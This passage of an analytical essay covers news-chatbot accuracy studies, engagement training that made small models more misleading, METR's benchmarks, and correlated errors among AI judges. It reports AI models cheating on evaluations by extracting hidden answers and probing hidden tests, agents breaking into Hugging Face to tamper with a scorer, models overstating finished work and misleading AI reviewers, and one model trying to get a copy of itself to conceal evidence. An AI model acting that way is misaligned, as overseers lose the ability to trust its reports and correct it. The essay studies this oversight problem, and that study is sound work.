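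They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included citing pages that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants together.

The 20% figure is a better guide than the 45% to how often a reader would be misinformed, because the 45% includes correct answers with bad links. The raters also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences. Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely make.

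A Polish repeat of the international study gave almost the same averages. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a press-readership research company put 60 queries to each of three assistants and found at least one significant error in 46% of answers. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because results for individual assistants differed between the studies. Gemini's error rate was 57%, lower than in the international study, while ChatGPT's was 55%, compared with 36%. The topics also differed, and errors were about twice as common on material from women's magazines as on material from national newspapers.

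Assistants have been improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of testing. No newer round seems to have followed, since Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July 2026.

Two later American tests counted errors more narrowly. In the first, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 Google searches on trending topics and compared the claims in Google's AI summaries with the pages those summaries cited (WashU, 2026). In the second, a consultancy working for a nonprofit group asked seven AI products voters' questions about the midterm elections, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

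| Test | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | Answers with any significant problem | 45% |
| EBU, 2025 | Answers with a significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| WashU, spring 2026 | Claims that the cited pages contradicted or did not support | about 11% |
| NPR, October 2026 | Answers with a clear error or misleading claim | 10.9% |
| NPR, October 2026 | Answers with a clear factual error | 5.1% |

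These rates can't show a trend, because the tests used different questions, products and definitions. In the election test, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of the test through a programming interface on which some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

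Chatbots do worst on fast-moving stories. The EBU's journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Societies depend on answers about fast-moving stories to notice that something has changed.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right. But on one day Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. This figure was too high because Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the running total of 14,526 for 1 August, which included that day's arrivals. Gemini and Claude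 sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 more than a year earlier.

Outdated figures can hide a downturn, and later a recovery, much as filling gaps in a survey with past data can. The chatbots gave old and current figures in the same confident tone, so readers had no warning that some were out of date.

Chatbots can also bypass reporters by drawing directly on official sources. Searchable, a company that helps businesses appear in AI answers, asked five AI products about local matters in 100 British towns and cities. According to Press Gazette, police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers about crime. The police are often the best source on recent incidents, but a poor one on whether they record crimes properly. The Chinese government made a similar mistake in 1959 when it checked reports of hunger by asking the officials responsible.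 Searchable could benefit from publishers' worries about AI, so its figures need independent replication.

### Models trained to win an audience

Most of these errors look accidental. Competition for readers could add others that nobody intends but that training rewards. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about the news.

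For the news task, a model read a real article and wrote two posts about it. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty readers, who commented on the posts and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the post that most readers preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. They tested the models on 1,024 new articles, and GPT-4o judged whether each post misrepresented its source.

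The table gives the results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had not made a model more popular.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
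| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training made every model at least slightly more popular and five of the six more misleading. El and Zou's summary reports the largest change, a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media, from about 17 misleading posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's posts became more accurate on the same task. For sales and elections, the summary pairs gains and harms from different models or training methods, so the table is a safer guide to which gains and harms occurred together.

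The results also depend on who the simulated readers are. El and Zou first gave the readers short biographies, then repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and education. On average over both models and methods, disinformation on social media rose by 71% with the first audience and 9% with the second. Disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average with the second audience. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased with both.

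A simulated reader cannot remember the event or look it up in another newspaper. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might notice invented details and punish them, which would weaken the effect. They tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that the gain in appeal can carry over to human buyers, but not that people would reward false news.

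The experiment is fairly good evidence that small models, at least, do not reliably follow an instruction to be truthful after being trained for popularity. It gives much less support to the premise that AI pushes indicators towards good news. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model exaggerated a disaster rather than hiding it, writing that a bombing in Quetta had killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78. If alarming news tends to get more engagement, the news might become like the watchdog in Christiano's story that always reports a problem, and readers might stop listening even when the hospitals really are failing.

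### When errors return to the training data

The loop in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, where developers retrain AI on conversations that AI has influenced, comes down to two equations. Let E be the average error in what people believe and Q the error in what AI tells them. In each round, the new values are:

- new E = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α × E + μ × (1 − κ) × Q]
- new Q = γ × Q + (1 − γ) × E

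People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another. When they pass on an error, it is multiplied by α. A filter removes a share κ of the AI's error before it spreads, and people discard a share δ of all error by checking or forgetting. In the second equation, γ is the share of the AI's training data that is older data, and the rest comes from society.

Errors die out if (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ × (1 − κ)] is below 1, and grow if it is above 1. This is because retraining gradually pulls the AI's error towards society's, and once the two are about equal, each round multiplies the error by this expression. As long as some training data comes from society, γ affects how fast errors shrink or grow, but not which of the two happens.

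For example, suppose people get 20% of their information from AI, resharing magnifies errors by 20%, and there is no filter. If people discard 20% of errors in each round, the expression is 0.8 × (0.96 + 0.2), or about 0.93, and errors die out. If they discard only 10%, it is about 1.04 and errors grow. At that rate, a filter that removed a quarter of the AI's error would bring the expression just below 1. Errors would also stop growing if the AI didn't learn from society. The AI's error would then be constant, and society's error would settle at about 1.3 times that level.

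In this model, errors can grow only if people magnify them by resharing. AI passes errors on without magnifying them, so adding AI to a stable society never makes it unstable unless AI also changes α or δ. With no AI, the second society in the example would have a value of 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, and its errors would grow even faster. But AI might well change both α and δ, because a recommender could make errors spread further, and readers who trust a fluent answer could check less.

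The model is a simplification that works best when errors are small. It has no reporters or any other source of new facts, so a newspaper's visit to the six hospitals could appear only as a higher δ. E measures the size of the error and not its direction, so the model describes how collective knowledge could decay but gives no reason to expect the news to become falsely cheerful.

### Accurate news without common facts

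Like false news, personalised news can prevent shared knowledge, but it can do so even when every word is true. Suppose 100,000 people in the hospital region use a feed that shows the story only to the 5,000 who usually read about health. A nurse who reads it can't tell whether her neighbours, her manager or the minister have seen it, as she could if it were on the front page. The Mexican villagers who heard the soap opera at home, and not over the loudspeaker, were in the same position.

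A chatbot can divide people further by giving them different true answers. If a nurse and a taxpayer both ask about the discharge software, she may get an accurate summary of the readmissions and he may get one of the savings. Both are better informed, but they have less to discuss with each other than two people who read the same article.

Correcting the two kinds of news also takes different work. Argentina's published inflation rate was false, but everyone saw the same number, so newspapers could say what was wrong with it. Personalised news may contain no error for a fact-checker to correct, so someone would have to notice what each group had not been shown.

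Some evidence suggests that chatbots adjust to the person asking. Omni's *Studie* summarises research by UNESCO and University College London in which AI models repeatedly backed away from correct statements about climate change when the user objected. The user then gets a worse answer, not just a different selection of true statements. Full Fact's test shows that answers can differ even without personal information. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

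The loss of common facts is still mostly a prediction. Weekly chatbot use for news is 18% among the keenest followers of news and 7% among people who get news once a day, so many users probably also see the main stories elsewhere. Google turns off its AI summaries for some kinds of news search, especially breaking news, and WashU's researchers saw them in only 7.5% of political searches. Social media can also create common knowledge, since anyone who sees two million views displayed on a post knows that many others have seen it. The Decoder mentions that chatbots may also expose people to a wider range of views. Knowledge of local and undramatic problems seems most at risk, since stories about them never had many readers and may now reach a different few through each feed.

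### AI that helps people find and check the news

AI also helps reporters find things that officials have not reported. In 2023, journalists at the *New York Times* trained software to look for bomb craters in satellite images of southern Gaza and then checked the results by hand. They identified more than 200 craters the size that 2,000-pound bombs leave, in an area where Israel had told civilians to go for safety. Nobody could have searched that many images quickly by eye, and the evidence did not depend on either side's account. A reporter on the hospital story could use a language model to sort thousands of patients' complaints and find the same pattern in six places. She would still have to call the patients, because the model might have grouped complaints that only sound alike.

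Chatbots can be better than search engines at rejecting propaganda. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, based on false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. The test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots caught the false premise. Over the whole test, they mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

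The test used stories that fact-checkers had already identified, so it measured how well chatbots pass on existing corrections. They may do less well with a new falsehood. A chatbot that avoids a false claim may also still use other content from the claim's source. Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots present content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

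In the Reuters Institute's survey, a third of people who use chatbots for news had asked one to assess whether a source was reliable. This use ranked highly in places with little press freedom or little trust in the news, such as Hong Kong and Hungary. People who click through from a chatbot are also more likely than search or social media users to say they want to verify what they have read. Chatbots can compare newspapers' accounts of an event, but somebody has to pay for the original reporting. The *Financial Times* has reported losing 25% to 30% of its readers from search, and the EBU blames AI answers for part of the wider decline.

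## Tests of AI ability that the tested systems cheat on

Investors and reporters who cover AI rely heavily on a few test scores. Some of the most influential come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and investors study METR's main chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or slowing down, and AI companies compete for higher scores on it. METR's tests are also the clearest case so far of AI systems cheating to improve an indicator the public relies on.

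### How METR measures ability

The chart plots each model's time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the four main steps in measuring it.

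1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times, and software checks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a task takes a person.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

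A model that completes almost all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and hardly any day-long ones has a 50% time horizon of about two hours. These times are how long the tasks take people. When an agent can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

The test suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. Estimates for the most capable models therefore depend on a small part of the suite, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

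METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would have little effect on the trend because it would affect every model in much the same way. Cheating could distort the trend more, because some models cheat far more than others.

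### One model, three results

METR (2026) reported in June that its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would decide its score.

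Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts the runs in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The widest interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

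Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves two honestly, fails at three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if METR excludes the runs with cheating. So the model's 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours if cheating counts as success, and shorter otherwise.

Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, but a run in which it cheated doesn't show whether it could have. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer key as the same as doing the work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several long tasks, and long tasks are the most informative about a strong model.

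METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Both are weaker evidence than a working test of its own, and a trend drawn from earlier models is a poor way to detect a sudden jump. METR caught the cheating, but the damage to its own measurement left it more dependent on OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

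### What it took to notice

An evaluation of this kind produces about 1,000 runs. METR normally uses language models and keyword searches to look for cheating in the runs, and staff flag more by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

The reviewers need a detailed record of what the agent did, and enough expertise to tell a clever solution from a forbidden one. For Sol, METR also had access to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. METR praised OpenAI for not training the model against this text. If developers penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating, it might learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

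METR needed OpenAI's cooperation for much of this. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR reports that they reviewed it for confidential material and that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

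Any cheating that reviewers missed still counts as a success, which would make even the figure of 11.3 hours too high.

In a much more serious incident a month later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, read the agents' written reasoning and published their findings in August. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

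This fits Christiano's argument that a system trained to get good reports already has enough reason to tamper with whatever produces them. It is weaker support for the later stages of his story, where machines keep people from finding out, because Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A model's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acted.

Here too the investigators relied on unusual access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what agents did, including the agents' raw reasoning. They used AI systems to help read the records. In a thread reproduced by The Code, one investigator wrote that they had no strong reason to think those systems would sabotage the investigation, but that overseeing AI was hard and looked likely to get harder.

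### AI reviewers that accept misleading work

As AI systems produce more work, people will probably ask other AI systems to check more of it. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes how this can fail. Its author had mostly used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on large and difficult projects. The models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, or presented a simulated result as a real one. Their ability to make work look good seemed to be improving faster than their ability to do it well.

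A second copy of the model, asked to review the work critically, assessed it reasonably well in simple cases. In harder cases, the first model's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer that the work had succeeded. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred.

In one case, several agents separately tried to raise a numerical score, and another model then described and merged their approaches. One approach got its high score through blatant cheating. The model that merged them did not clearly point this out, and acknowledged it immediately but only when asked.

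Choosing among many attempts makes the problem worse. If ten agents each have a 10% chance of cheating, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will. If cheated results look better than honest ones, a reviewer who picks the best-looking result will choose a cheated one about that often. The essay reports that runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better.

These observations come from one user, who says the way he uses AI makes such faults more common and more visible. He often found it hard to tell whether a model was misbehaving or had misunderstood. He does not think the models were sabotaging his work, and reviews that looked for a specific kind of cheating usually found it. He gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist in work that even experts find hard to judge. Judging whether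 a policy has made people better off is arguably such work.

### Scores that lose meaning without cheating

A test can also stop working when nobody cheats. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems now reach top scores within months on tests their designers expected to remain difficult for years. Once the best models all score 98%, the test no longer shows which is better or whether they are still improving. METR's 16-hour limit is a similar problem, since a suite with few very long tasks cannot distinguish well between models that can do most of them.

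A model can also score higher by reproducing answers from its training data, which may include websites where a public test's questions and answers have been posted. This breaks no rule and the developer may not know about it, but the score no longer measures how well the model solves new problems. An error in the answer key lowers the score of a model that answers correctly.

The choice of tasks causes a subtler gap between test results and real work. METR designs its tasks so that software can score them, but it found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. He says the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models could reliably complete inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. His comparison uses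 OpenAI's own data on different work, so it doesn't show that METR's measurements were wrong, but it does suggest that readers shouldn't treat a time horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an office.

METR has responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are less able to cheat by exploiting bugs in scoring software when people judge the work, but human judging costs more, and a persuasive write-up can still mislead the judges.

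### A company that rates its own progress

AI companies hold some of the most important facts about AI progress. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its own models do. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

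Anthropic's models rated the work, using internal messages and other company records. Anthropic was therefore measuring itself, and the AI helped to judge its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

As long as Anthropic used the same method for both months, a constant bias in the rater cannot explain the rise. If the rater wrongly credited Claude with leading one in ten of the tasks it did not lead, a true share of 18% would appear as 26%, but the February index would have been about 10%, and it was below 1%. A growing bias could explain part of the rise. For example, more of the work may have become borderline, or Claude's descriptions of its own work may have become more persuasive. People could test for this by rating a random sample of the same tasks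 without seeing the model's ratings.

Anthropic did let an outside group, METR, examine a related question by studying internal data and interviewing staff over 11 weeks. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate does not confirm the 26%, because a company can hand over a large share of its work without speeding up by the same amount.

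The study shows how far a self-assessment can be from an outside estimate. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by as much.

Anthropic's formal reports were closer to METR's estimate, but the public version was more reassuring than the private one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found a figure above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's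 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Publishing the details would carry a real risk, but without them the public mostly has to trust METR.

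### Will the cheating stay visible?

The Sol case can support either side of the argument about proxy drift. AI distorted an indicator, but specialists noticed and told the public, whereas Volkswagen's diesels were on sale for about seven years before the public learned what they did. METR is somewhat reassured that the model's faults were fairly overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had revealed some of them. It expects people would also detect more alarming tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power.

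But people caught the cheating while they could still read and understand the records. METR warns that it might worry more if later models show far fewer faults, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told IT Brew that developers may inadvertently train models to hide from monitors (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*).

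Some models now rarely cheat visibly on at least one test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated only 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. On CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's test, the lowest rate was higher, at 11% for Opus 5.5, and the next lowest was 39%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The tests differ in their tasks and possibly in the models they cover, so a low rate on one of them doesn't show that a model is honest in general.

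A low rate of detected cheating can mean that a model rarely cheats or that reviewers rarely catch it. The detected rate would be 1% if a model cheated in 1% of runs and reviewers caught every case, or if it cheated in 20% of runs and reviewers caught one case in twenty. Reading more transcripts will not distinguish these possibilities if the transcripts contain no evidence of the missed cheating.

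Tasks that are impossible to do honestly can help evaluators detect cheating, because any pass points to cheating or a faulty test, even if the record looks innocent. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. Evaluators can use this check without following the model's reasoning. But it fails if a model can recognise the impossible tasks and behaves well only on those, much as Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions only when they detected a test. METR saw Sol reason a good deal about its test environment, so evaluators would have to make impossible tasks look like ordinary ones and keep replacing them.

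## What makes a measurement channel independent, and whether one can be kept

People have exposed misleading indicators in quite different ways, and some took much longer than others.

| Case | Where the distortion entered | What exposed it | Time until exposure | Did correction follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's grain harvest, 1958 | Local officials' reports | Visits to villages by leaders and Mao's guards | Over two years | Yes, but the public never got an honest account |
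| Argentina's inflation, 2007 | The statistics institute's calculations | Shoppers' experience, then online prices | Under a year | Only after about nine years |
| US jobs figures, 2024 and 2025 | A model of new and closing firms | Unemployment insurance records | Up to about a year | Yes |
| Gujarat's pollution audits | Auditors' invented readings | Repeat measurements by engineering colleges | About 15 years | Partly, since the dirtiest factories in the experiment polluted less |
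| Volkswagen's diesels | Software that recognised the test | Driving the cars on real roads | Five years, and two more until the public knew | Yes |
| US Senate polls, 2026 | Probably pollsters' guesses about who would vote | The election | Weeks | Too early to tell |
| Chatbots' answers about news, 2025 | The chatbots' summaries | Journalists who checked the answers | Unknown | Partly, since error rates fell |
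| Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | The model's cheating | Reviewers who read records of its work | Weeks | METR warned readers but had no sound score to give them |

The table makes exposure look more reliable than it is, because it can include only distortions that someone has exposed. Still, the delays suggest that errors surface sooner when checks are routine. Errors in the jobs figures came to light within about a year because the insurance records arrive every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Nobody routinely measured diesel emissions on the road or repeated the Gujarat auditors' readings, so those errors lasted until a researcher happened to look.

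A second measurement helps only if it does not repeat the errors of the first. This independence is a matter of degree, and statisticians have a formula for it.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose ten companies poll the public on the same question, and their errors are typically the same size. If the errors are unrelated, averaging the polls reduces the variance of the error (its average squared size) to a tenth of a single poll's. If all ten companies recruit from the same online panel, their errors partly move together, so averaging helps less.

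Let n be the number of polls and r the correlation between any two polls' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average is then the variance of one poll multiplied by (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n. An average of m fully independent polls would have 1/m of the variance of one poll. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent polls that the n polls are really worth:

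effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With r = 0.5, ten polls are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent polls. A hundred are worth just under 2, and no number of polls is worth more than 1/r. With r = 0.1, ten polls are worth about 5.3. A government with money for one more poll should therefore usually pay for one that reaches people in a different way.

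### Why a shared bias does not show

The formula describes errors that vary. A constant bias shared by every indicator is harder to find. Each reading is the truth plus the shared bias plus some noise of its own, so subtracting one reading from another leaves only noise. The indicators therefore agree equally well whether they are all accurate or all 30 points too high. A constant bias does not raise r either, because correlation measures how errors vary together.

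Suppose 50% of patients are satisfied with their hospital. Three large surveys pass their answers through the same AI system, which adds 10 points to each result. Each survey also has noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The results might be 59%, 60% and 62%, and their agreement looks reassuring. A fourth survey has no bias, but it reaches only about 150 people in person, so its noise has a standard deviation of 4 points.

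The average of the three large surveys has a standard error of 2/√3, or about 1.2 points. The expected gap between that average and the small survey is 10 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 1.2²), or about 4.2. Statisticians usually take a gap seriously when it exceeds about two standard errors. One round of surveys would show a gap that large about two times in three. Four independent rounds halve the standard error to 2.1 and raise the chance to over 99%. Over those four rounds, roughly 600 interviews in the small survey could reveal a bias that the three much larger surveys share.

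Smaller biases take far longer to find, because halving the bias quadruples the number of rounds needed. With a bias of 2 points, the expected gap would take about 17 rounds to reach two standard errors, or nearly a year and a half with a monthly survey. Slow proxy drift might begin with biases of about this size.

A gap also shows only that some figure is wrong. Going with the majority would mean trusting the three biased surveys over the accurate one, so readers need to know how each figure was produced. An imperfect measure can still be a useful check as long as its own error stays steady. If the fourth survey had always read 3 points below the others and the difference grew to 13, something would have changed in one of the channels.

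### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Having a second AI system check the first is a cheap way to add a channel. The check adds less the more often the two systems make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Neither company had announced any connection,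 so a customer who bought both might have assumed the models were independent.

Shared errors distort the grades when one model grades another. The grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so it tends to overrate weaker models. It also rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself, so it tends to underrate stronger ones.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so guessing may be too low a baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author, Garg, with the earlier study, adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Much of the apparent correlation then disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the method measures difficulty by how many models fail, so it counts any question that all the models miss as simply hard. As a result, when the analysis covered only OpenAI's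 models, they seemed not to share errors at all. The correlation reappeared once the analysis included models from other companies.

This dispute matters less to someone who wants a checker than to someone deciding whether a person would have done better. If two models both miss an error, it goes uncaught, even if they missed it because it was hard to find.

Kohli tested this with nine models from seven companies, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The answer chosen by most of 100 people was counted as correct. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to about 4 to 5.8 independent judges, though the comparison favors people because the correct answers were set by a human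 majority.

More capable models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right over 90% of the time on the main test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Weaker open-weight models made largely different mistakes, with an average correlation of just 0.07 between their errors and those of the leading models. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

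The mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). The best models are therefore the better choice for getting an answer, but a weaker, different model, like the small hospital survey, may be better at revealing what they all miss.

Choosing a model from a different vendor does not reliably avoid shared errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an AI auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was checking. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. To find out whether two models make different errors, a customer would have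 to test both on cases with known answers.

AI panels can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were worth only about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel outperformed each judge alone. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also finds that agreement between models can be a good check on their reasoning. But comparing answers can't reveal an error when every model gives the same wrong answer, as happened on about 2% of 198 science problems. In one case, the models did so because they shared a convention for reporting energy per mole.

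People are a better check only if they have not already picked up AI's errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied forecasts on the website Metaculus. The errors of three older AI models had a correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for people. The 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because all forecasters share the uncertainty of the event itself. Two forecasters who always say 50% will have identical errors even if neither has made a mistake.

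Spiro also found that human forecasts did not detectably move towards the AI models' answers after ChatGPT appeared, beyond what new information would explain. This result bears more directly on whether people can still serve as a check, and it is mildly encouraging. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters.

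All these studies used questions whose answers were known or later became known. They measured shared mistakes in general, but none tested whether models share a bias towards good news. That bias could be smaller than the correlations suggest, or much larger if developers all train their models to please similar customers.

### A public measure becomes a target

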